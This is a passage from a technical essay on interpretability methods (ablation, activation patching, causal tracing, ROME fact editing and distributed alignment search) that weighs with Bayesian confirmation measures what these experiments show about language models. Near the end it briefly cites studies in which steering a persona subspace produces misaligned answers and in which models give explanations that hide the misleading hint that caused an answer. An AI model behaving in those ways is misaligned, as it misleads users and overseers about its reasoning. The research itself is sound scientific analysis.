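They also found that when they replaced activations with those from prompts containing different names, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This is a problem for using damage to measure a circuit's importance, because the damage can evidently depend on the replacement activations as well as the importance of what they replaced.

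### What a narrow interval adds

Experiments on circuits use a limited number of prompts, so chance could explain some of their results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a way to measure this uncertainty even when researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for repeated checks, each of which is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. A 95% confidence sequence does, because it is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

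This protection widens the interval. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple method gives an interval of about ±0.03 after 2,000 prompts if the researcher fixes that number in advance, but ±0.07 if the researcher may stop at any time. Asiaee also uses a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the scores arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the interval excludes every value against which the gambler has reached 20. The intervals are narrow when the scores vary little.

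Asiaee applied both methods to indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads. The experiment copied the heads' activations from a normal prompt into a run on an altered one, and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned:

recovery = (patched − altered) ÷ (normal − altered)

Recovery is calculated from logit differences and limited to between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.964 for the three name movers and 0.972 for the 13-head circuit. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals were about ±0.005. It took only 110 prompts to establish that the name movers' average recovery was at least 0.90.

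The three name mover heads can restore about 96% of the behaviour, but removing them reduces it by only 5–11%. Both results can be true if these heads are enough to produce the answer and other heads can produce it when they are removed.

A narrow interval makes it unlikely that high recovery was a fluke of the chosen prompts, but it doesn't rule out other hypotheses that predict high recovery. For example, the name movers might compute which name is right, or they might pass on a result that earlier heads computed. Patching their outputs would restore the answer either way.

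Suppose recovery above 0.95 has probability 0.8 under H and 0.5 under its rivals. If a small experiment misclassifies recovery as above or below 0.95 in 10% of cases, a report of "above 0.95" has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 ÷ 0.50, or about 1.5. Testing thousands more prompts could raise this to at most 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, which is the ratio when there is no uncertainty about the measurement.

Mechanistic hypotheses rarely predict precise effect sizes. If they did, the precision of the estimate would matter much more. For example, if one mechanism implied a recovery of 0.90 and another implied 0.965, an estimate of 0.964 ± 0.07 would fit both, but an estimate of 0.964 ± 0.005 would exclude the first.

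The interval also applies only to the chosen intervention. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small image classifier by swapping internal values between images. The simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 0.1 probability of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. More data would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which swap probability gives the better test of the mechanism. Asiaee likewise says that the method addresses how to estimate an effect, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

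### Combining ablation and patching results

If ablation and activation patching both point to the same head, adding their L values requires the independence assumed under modularity. That independence is doubtful for experiments on the same head.

A backup that hides the effect of ablation will often also hide the effect of patching in activations from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues place both interventions on a single scale, where 1 is the component's normal activation, 0 removes the information that distinguishes two contrasting prompts, and −1 substitutes the activation from the opposite prompt. In four larger language models judging whether statements were true, the contributions of later components changed roughly linearly between 1 and −1. Lines fitted at three points explained 65–91% of the variation at points left out of the fit. To the extent that the linear relationship holds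 for a head, the result of ablating it largely determines the result of patching it.

A shared flaw can make false positives correlated too. Suppose each experiment alone has the rates assumed above, 0.6 and 0.05, but after one finds a drop, the other finds one with probability 0.95 if the head matters and 0.5 if it doesn't.

| Results | Combined likelihood ratio if independent | Combined likelihood ratio if correlated |
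|---|---|---|
| Both find a drop | 144 to 1 for H | 23 to 1 for H |
| Only one finds a drop | 5.1 to 1 for H | 1.2 to 1 for H |
| Neither finds a drop | 5.6 to 1 against H | 2.5 to 1 against H |

*All values are calculated from rates assumed for illustration.*

When the experiments are correlated, a second null result adds almost nothing to the 2.4 to 1 evidence from the first. Starting from a prior of 0.1, two drops would raise the probability of H to only 0.72 if the experiments were correlated, compared with 0.94 if they were independent.

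Some methods complement ablation better than others. Path patching to the logits holds the other attention heads fixed, so backup heads cannot respond and hide the effect. Denoising can reveal a head that is sufficient but not necessary. However, both use the same prompts and metric as an ablation on the same task, so they may produce the same false positives.

The most independent evidence in the original study came from a test on random tokens instead of the task's prompts. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of these tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token. The two heads they had labelled previous-token heads ranked first and second out of 144. If all pairs of heads were equally likely to take the top two places, the probability of this result would be 1 in 10,296. No flaw in the name prompts or the logit difference could have produced it.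 However, it supports only the claim that these heads attend to the previous token, not that the model uses them to identify indirect objects.

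## Whether tracing a fact shows where it is stored

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must hold that connection somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, an early form of activation patching, to look for where. They concluded that certain middle layers mediate the recall of facts, meaning that the answer depends on information passing through them. They also concluded that the weights of those layers store the facts, but tracing supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

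### How causal tracing works

The method runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here, "Space Needle"). The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher sets one activation, at one layer and token, back to its clean value. The rest of the network then runs on from there.

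Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarise the result:

total effect = probability in the clean run − probability in the corrupted run

indirect effect = probability in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also recovered some of the probability, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. Restoring only MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs there recovered 1.6.

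The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers added, so restoring it doesn't show which layer added the information needed to recall the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the stream while holding the MLPs at the same token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped the model recall the fact, whereas restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs made no comparable difference. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs compute something that recall needs.

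### How well the mediation claim has held up

The sharpness of the peak depends on the noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared, and across settings noise gave peaks two to five times higher than replacement did, possibly because noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training and disrupt its normal processing. Meng and colleagues had found their results robust to different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer correctly. They add that researchers now seldom use the noise method.

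The location also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the early MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the largest effects came from early attention layers. The main DeepSeek example is a distilled version of Qwen, so it adds little independent evidence. Holding those attention layers to their corrupted outputs barely reduced the effect, which seemed to conflict with the restoration result. Choe and colleagues attributed this to the intervention not fully suppressing attention, and a stronger one, which zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time, did implicate attention.

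Other evidence supports the original account. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early and late sites in all four models it traced, even though diffusion models fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Removing MLP outputs pointed to the same early site. Early or middle MLPs at the end of the subject therefore seem to mediate factual recall in many models, though not all.

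### The case for storage

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. But the middle layers could mediate recall without storing anything about Seattle. They might combine the tokens of "Space Needle" into a representation of one landmark. Later layers might then look up its city. Restoring that representation would also bring back "Seattle".

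To test storage, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the MLP's internal activation for the subject, and the value v is an output that would make the model give a new answer. The edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, and the C term keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

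Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that they hadn't edited, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits at layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing, carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

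### Editing works where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing and editing pick out the same layers for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. Their main score was the increase in the probability of the new answer as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where the tracing effect is strongest.

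A larger tracing effect did not predict more successful editing. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect could explain part of this. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. In other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. Its contribution was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite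 a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the network's output. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact although only some do, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think tracing has revealed a real role for MLPs at the subject's last token.

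Their result greatly weakens editing as evidence of storage. Suppose, loosely based on the average scores, that an edit succeeds with probability 0.99 at a layer that stores the fact and 0.96 at one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, so a successful edit would raise the probability of storage from 0.5 to only 0.51. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there.

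An edited fact may not behave like the original. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) read GPT-2 XL's leading next-token candidates at each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. They also found that the layer tracing identified for the Eiffel Tower's location moved between 12, 16 and 20 as they reworded the prompt, which would be odd if tracing identified a fixed storage site. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they show only that such cases exist.

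Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made its answers more truthful by editing those heads' activations. With the original editing method, the selected heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location, random sets of heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model.

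They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five could match full fine-tuning. If random heads don't store truthfulness, the finding "the best edit at this single head works as well as fine-tuning" has a measured false-positive rate of 5/24, or 21%, and so a likelihood ratio of at most 4.8. The sample is small, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 42%.

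The best reply to Hase and colleagues is that an edit's immediate success is too easy a test. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested whether the old answers came back in multiple-choice questions or after retraining on half of the edited facts. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits lasted better when they targeted the MLPs that add facts to the subject's representation. For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues found these layers by looking for where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rose rapidly. So localisation can help choose where to edit, but perhaps not when it is based only on the model's output.

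### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

Papers that make the mediation claim have often made the storage claim too. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Meng and colleagues with being the first "to prove" that GPT-like models store facts in local, editable modules. *Moir* (2026), which proposes an editing method, uses causal tracing to choose layers in six models and interprets one result as "highly localized factual storage".

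Let H be the hypothesis that the middle MLPs mediate recall, and X the claim that their weights store the fact. Let E be the finding that tracing effects peak at those layers. Assume H has a prior probability of 0.3, and X has probability 0.5 if H is true. Assume also that E has probability 0.9 if H is true, whether or not X is true, and 0.2 if H is false.

| Hypothesis | Prior | P(E given hypothesis) | P(E given its negation) | Posterior | D | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
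|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation (H) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Mediation with storage (H and X) | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Mediation without storage (H and not-X) | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

*All values are assumed for illustration or calculated from assumed values.*

On every measure, the finding supports "mediation with storage" and "mediation without storage" equally. If the layers mediate recall, the odds that they store the fact are 1 to 1 both before and after tracing.

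This is an instance of the problem of irrelevant conjunction, in which evidence that supports a hypothesis can also support that hypothesis combined with an unrelated claim. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that evidence for a hypothesis must also support everything the hypothesis entails, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the special consequence condition. "Mediation with storage" entails storage, so under this condition tracing would support storage too. The same reasoning could be used to support any claim by attaching it to H.

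Accounts based on increases in probability avoid this by rejecting the principle. If X had probability 0.5 whether or not H was true, and made no difference to E, the finding would leave that probability unchanged. In fact tracing, however, X isn't wholly independent of H. If the layers could not store the fact without mediating its recall, the probability of storage would rise from 0.15 to 0.33, but only because mediation became more probable.

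Adding X to H halves both the prior and the posterior, so D, their difference, also halves, while R, their ratio, stays the same. L falls because the negation of "H and X" includes mediation without storage, which predicts the finding as well as "H and X" does.

Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, and Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, argue that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis should reduce its support. The addition reduces support on D and L but not on R, so a researcher using R loses nothing by claiming more than the experiment tested. Critics count this against R. If X were a much more specific claim, with probability 0.01 given H, the plain ratio would still be 2.2, while D would drop to 0.004.

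L's penalty is limited, however, because the likelihood ratio can never drop below the plain ratio. For that very specific claim, the likelihood ratio would also be about 2.2. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) calls R's result "disturbing" but doubts that switching to L solves the real problem.

Defenders of R reply that equal support is correct. Pitts (2011) argues in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism* that adding an irrelevant claim should make no difference because it is irrelevant, and that the evidence doesn't support the added claim itself. On the other measures, support for the combination depends on how probable someone finds the irrelevant claim. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, also finds solutions that work on only some measures unconvincing, and argues that the intuition behind the problem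 is mistaken.

Crupi and Tentori raise a harder version, in which the evidence counts against the hypothesis. Suppose tracing had found no peak. On the same assumptions, D would be −0.25 for mediation but only −0.12 for mediation with storage, and the likelihood ratio L would rise from 0.125 to 0.15 when storage is added. On both measures, adding an untested claim would partly protect the hypothesis from the evidence against it. It would give no protection on R, the plain ratio, which is 0.17 for both hypotheses. The measure Z works well in both situations. Adding storage lowers Z from 0.51 to 0.21 when there is a peak, and leaves it at −0.83 when there is none.

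For readers of a tracing paper, the useful comparison is between storage and no storage, given mediation. The finding is neutral between these on every measure, assuming it is equally likely with and without storage. That assumption may not be exactly right, because the experiment that held MLPs to their corrupted outputs showed that they compute something important, which could be a lookup. If the finding had probability 0.9 with storage and 0.8 without, it would raise the probability of storage given mediation from 0.5 to 0.53.

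### Experiments that would bear on storage

Testing whether the layers store the fact requires a finding that is more probable if they do than if they don't, even if they mediate recall in both cases. Intervening on weights is more promising than intervening on activations. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching an activation also overwrites everything computed upstream, so it can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along.

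They fine-tuned four models on new facts, mostly about invented films, and then ran the original models with some of the fine-tuned weights swapped in. This recovered nearly all the new knowledge when the fine-tuned weights were used only on the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, and almost none when they were used only on the other tokens.

In some cases the last token was enough for recall. In Gemma and Llama 3, much of this late recall came from MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. This doesn't fit well with Meng and colleagues' proposal that attention copies an already retrieved fact to the end of the prompt. The proposal better fits GPT-2 XL, where late recall was weak and the actor's name mattered more. However, facts learned in fine-tuning may be stored differently from those learned in the original training.

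Another approach is to decide in advance which weights will store a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of synthetic people. They restricted training on each group of profiles to its own random 5% of the eligible weights, then tested whether methods for removing knowledge changed the right weights, using the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515, and a method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the memorised email addresses nearly as well, but further training recovered the fewest addresses from models edited with the method given the right weights. A change in the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that an edit reached the stored information, and resistance to relearning is probably better evidence.

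Boglioni and colleagues didn't run causal tracing, and weights scattered across most of the network would be a poor test of a method that selects layers. A more direct experiment would plant each fact in the MLP weights of a single layer, use different layers for different facts, and trace them all. The share of facts for which tracing peaks at the planted layer would estimate P(E given H and X). Counting how often a layer that mediates recall but doesn't hold the fact shows the peak would estimate P(E given H and not-X).

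If a fact was added by fine-tuning, researchers could also restore one layer's weights to their earlier values and check whether the fact disappears under every wording and is hard to relearn. Suppose this happens with probability 0.7 if the layer mediates recall and stores the fact, and 0.1 otherwise. Observing it after the tracing result would raise the probability of "mediation with storage" from 0.33 to 0.77. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a network could store a fact across many layers rather than in one.

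## Patching a direction the model does not use

Causal tracing restores a network's whole activation at one layer and token, or one component's whole contribution to it. The network may use only a small part of this. If it represents a concept along a single direction in activation space, a more precise experiment would change the activation along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

### Searching for a direction

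To patch a direction, a researcher runs the network on two prompts and measures the position of each activation along a unit vector v, which is the dot product of the activation with v. The patch moves one activation along v until its position matches the other's:

patched activation = original activation + (source position − original position) × v

Choosing v is the hard part. A probe, or the difference between two average activations, gives a direction without any patching. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that has the predicted effect when patched. The researcher picks a variable, such as which of two names comes first, and works out what the network should answer if only that variable changed. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction, but not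 the network, to make that answer more probable after the patch. The method can also learn a subspace of several directions, and a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many to include. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

This training rewards a direction for changing the answer, whether or not the network relies on it when nobody is patching.

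### How two unused parts make a working patch

A patch along a direction can succeed only if the two prompts differ along it and moving along it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. A disconnected direction varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, while a dormant direction can affect the output but barely varies on ordinary inputs. A direction halfway between them has both properties.

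Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value

The signal travels through the third value, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). The patch comes from a run with input 5, where the hidden values are (5, 0, 5).

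| What the patch changes | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Combined direction, (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

*All values follow from the weights of the network.*

The two runs are 4 ÷ √2 apart along the combined direction. Moving the activation that far adds 2 to both the first and second values. The change to the first has no effect, but the change to the second adds 4 to the output. The patch has used a difference that does not affect the network's output to create a hidden value that never occurs on ordinary inputs. It is as successful as patching the third value when judged by the output alone.

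### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers read that signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Its hidden layer has 3,072 values and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output.

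They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in the search. Their main score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. A score above 100% means that, on average, the network gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

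| What the patch changes | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

*All values are measurements from Makelov and colleagues. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the name movers' queries ignore it.*

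Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. The residual direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and other evidence also supported it. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, and only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts to it depending on the order of the names.

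Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights, adding the effect of each patch to the real layer's output. The direction they found removed even more of the logit difference than the one in the trained MLP. Random weights have learned nothing about names, so such a direction can exist merely because of the MLP's position in the network.

For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For each pair, they searched for a separate direction to patch that would change the model's answer, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching these directions often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP layer, or the direction without its disconnected part, had almost no effect.

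They then showed that, in layers 20 to 35, intervening along one direction closely approximates an edit made with ROME, the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the intervention barely raised the probability of the new answer. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little, since an edit can open a dormant pathway through an MLP that never stored the fact.

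Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching again, comparing how much ordinary activations vary along that part and along the rest, and patching the whole component. They also recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, through which all the information at a token must pass, and identifying which components write to the direction and read from it.

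### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the decomposition test rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third value is supposed to be the genuine pathway. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the original effect.

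The same arithmetic gives 40% for the combined direction, so the test would favour the wrong direction. But this calculation uses a remainder shorter than a unit vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line the remainder spans, which requires rescaling it to unit length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but it restores the full effect for both directions. With or without rescaling, the test cannot identify the genuine pathway in this network, because the output depends on only one direction. An MLP that writes to 768 dimensions gives the test more information, but Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine direction can have a disconnected part.

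They also regard the MLP result as a null result, since the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. But a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for instance by lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits spread a signal over several components, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the difference, even if that alone cannot change the answer.

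The reply is more persuasive on factual recall, where each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. The direction only had to produce the other prompt's answer, so it might not work for any other fact. This criticism does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new names and a new template.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what it means for a network to use a direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the tiny network makes the combined direction take over the role of the third value. The MLP in GPT-2 might likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out, and the patch would then reveal one of them by disrupting the cancellation. They consider this unlikely, partly because it would require nearly exact cancellation in many MLPs. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported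 case of this as an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure.

A successful patch comes close to proving that an intervention along the direction can control the answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the concept reaches the output along that direction on ordinary inputs. Explaining the network's normal behaviour requires the second claim, and for that purpose "illusion" seems a fair description of the MLP result.

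### Later tests for dormant pathways

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use "pathway exclusivity" to mean the assumption that a patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section that stated assumptions of this kind.

One way to test the assumption is to check whether a patch creates activations that the network would not normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods do this, including a version of distributed alignment search. They consider the change harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, though the classification can depend on the claim being tested. Penalizing unnatural activations during the search reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter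 model without lowering accuracy.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. They expressed each effect as a share of the total effect, the change in the answer's log odds when the entire prompt is replaced. Their main survey covered 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models with up to a billion parameters.

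Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of these locations. At one verb in a film review, for example, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the total effect and patching the learned direction produced 86%. At least when effects are small enough to be additive, this can happen only if patching the rest of the activation moves the answer in the opposite direction.

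At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction changed the answer even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with one other region. The median effect of the direction at these locations was only 4% of the total. Holding the later attention weights at their original values removed 75% of the summed effect, so these patches worked largely by changing where the model attended.

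The training objective explains much of the excess over the total effect. At the last activation before the output, directions trained with the usual cross-entropy loss reached 1.6 to 3.0 times the total effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same initial directions but trained them to match the total effect, the typical result was within 3% of it. The excess persisted on held-out prompts.

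Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is a useful check on the size of the effect, but it can miss a dormant pathway. In the tiny network, patching all three hidden values gives an output of 5, the same as patching the combined direction. The check can also cast doubt on a valid direction, since the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

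### Optimised and fixed directions as evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that a component passes the concept to the output along the tested direction, and let E be the finding that patching this direction substantially changes the answer. If a search selected the direction for its effect on the answer, E may be likely even when H is false.

The survey by Tanyel and Ayvaz gives a rough estimate of how often patching a learned direction has an effect at locations the network does not use. Patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 locations, but patching only the learned direction did at 4,300 of them, or 93%. If the network does not use those locations, 93% is the false-positive rate, and a significant effect has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.08. Only about a tenth of the 4,300 effects exceeded 43% of the total effect, so the false-positive rate for an effect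 that large would be about 9%, and its likelihood ratio could be as high as 11. These rates are approximate because some of the locations may contribute only in combination with several others.

A direction that researchers fix beforehand can't have been fitted to the test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, saved a subspace to disk before creating the misaligned models it studied. Adding it to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size produced none. This experiment used steering, which adds a vector, rather than patching, which swaps values between prompts, but choosing in advance has the same advantage for both.

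The table compares the two procedures. The fixed direction has a lower P(E given H) because the researchers may have chosen it slightly wrongly.

| Direction | Prior | P(E given H) | P(E given not-H) | Posterior | D | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.27 | 1.4 |
| Fixed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 4.17 | 20 |
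| Fixed, with earlier support | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.23 | 20 |

*The priors and likelihoods are assumptions for illustration, and the other columns follow from them.*

With equal priors, the fixed direction scores much higher than the optimised one on every measure. But researchers often fix a direction because they already have good reason to believe in it. If its prior is 0.80, the fixed direction scores slightly lower on R than the optimised one, even though its test was far more demanding. It still scores higher on D and L.

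A failed search, by contrast, is stronger evidence against H than a failed patch along a fixed direction. On these numbers, it counts against H by 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 for the fixed direction. If Wu and colleagues are right that the search in GPT-2's MLP found nothing, that is reasonably good evidence that the MLP does not carry the order of the names, as Makelov and colleagues also believe.

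### What further tests add

Even if H is false, an optimised direction can succeed by overfitting the training prompts or by opening a dormant pathway. A held-out test mainly guards against overfitting. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the subspace that represents a carried digit in arithmetic, using 1,024 pairs of problems for training and another 256 to choose among runs. The selected subspaces did not work reliably on new problems. A direction that opens a dormant pathway can still pass a held-out test, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 did by keeping a substantial effect on new names and a new template.

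Suppose H has a prior of 0.2, and overfitting and a dormant pathway each have a prior of 0.4. The researcher then obtains three results in turn:

| Result | P given H | P given overfitting | P given a dormant pathway | Likelihood ratio | Posterior of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works on training prompts | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| It works on held-out prompts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
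| It works without its disconnected part | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.83 |

*The priors and the probabilities of each result are assumptions for illustration, and the last two columns follow from them.*

The held-out test makes overfitting improbable but cannot distinguish H from a dormant pathway, which still has a probability of 0.56 after the second result. The decomposition provides the most evidence, provided that genuine directions usually pass it. Wu and colleagues in effect dispute the 0.80 probability assigned to their passing. If that probability were 0.30, passing would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the probability of H to only 0.65. Failing would count against H by 1.3 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1.

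Researchers can also measure the advantage optimisation gives. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) counts only the margin by which a learned subspace outperforms a random subspace and another baseline. A random subspace is a lenient comparison, though, because it hasn't been optimised.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a stricter control, a direction fitted to scrambled labels, to study whether language models draw on a misleading hint when they explain the answer it caused. In one model, a direction fitted to predict the hint had a clearly larger effect than a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect. The equivalent control for distributed alignment search would be to repeat the whole search many times with scrambled targets. The share of searches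 that matched the reported effect would estimate the false-positive rate due to optimisation, for which the tables above use an assumed value.

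## Different mechanisms that fit the same experiments

Overfitting and dormant pathways are only two of the rivals that a mechanistic hypothesis may face. P(E given not-H) covers every rival at once. It is the average of the probabilities that the rivals give the finding, weighted by each rival's prior:

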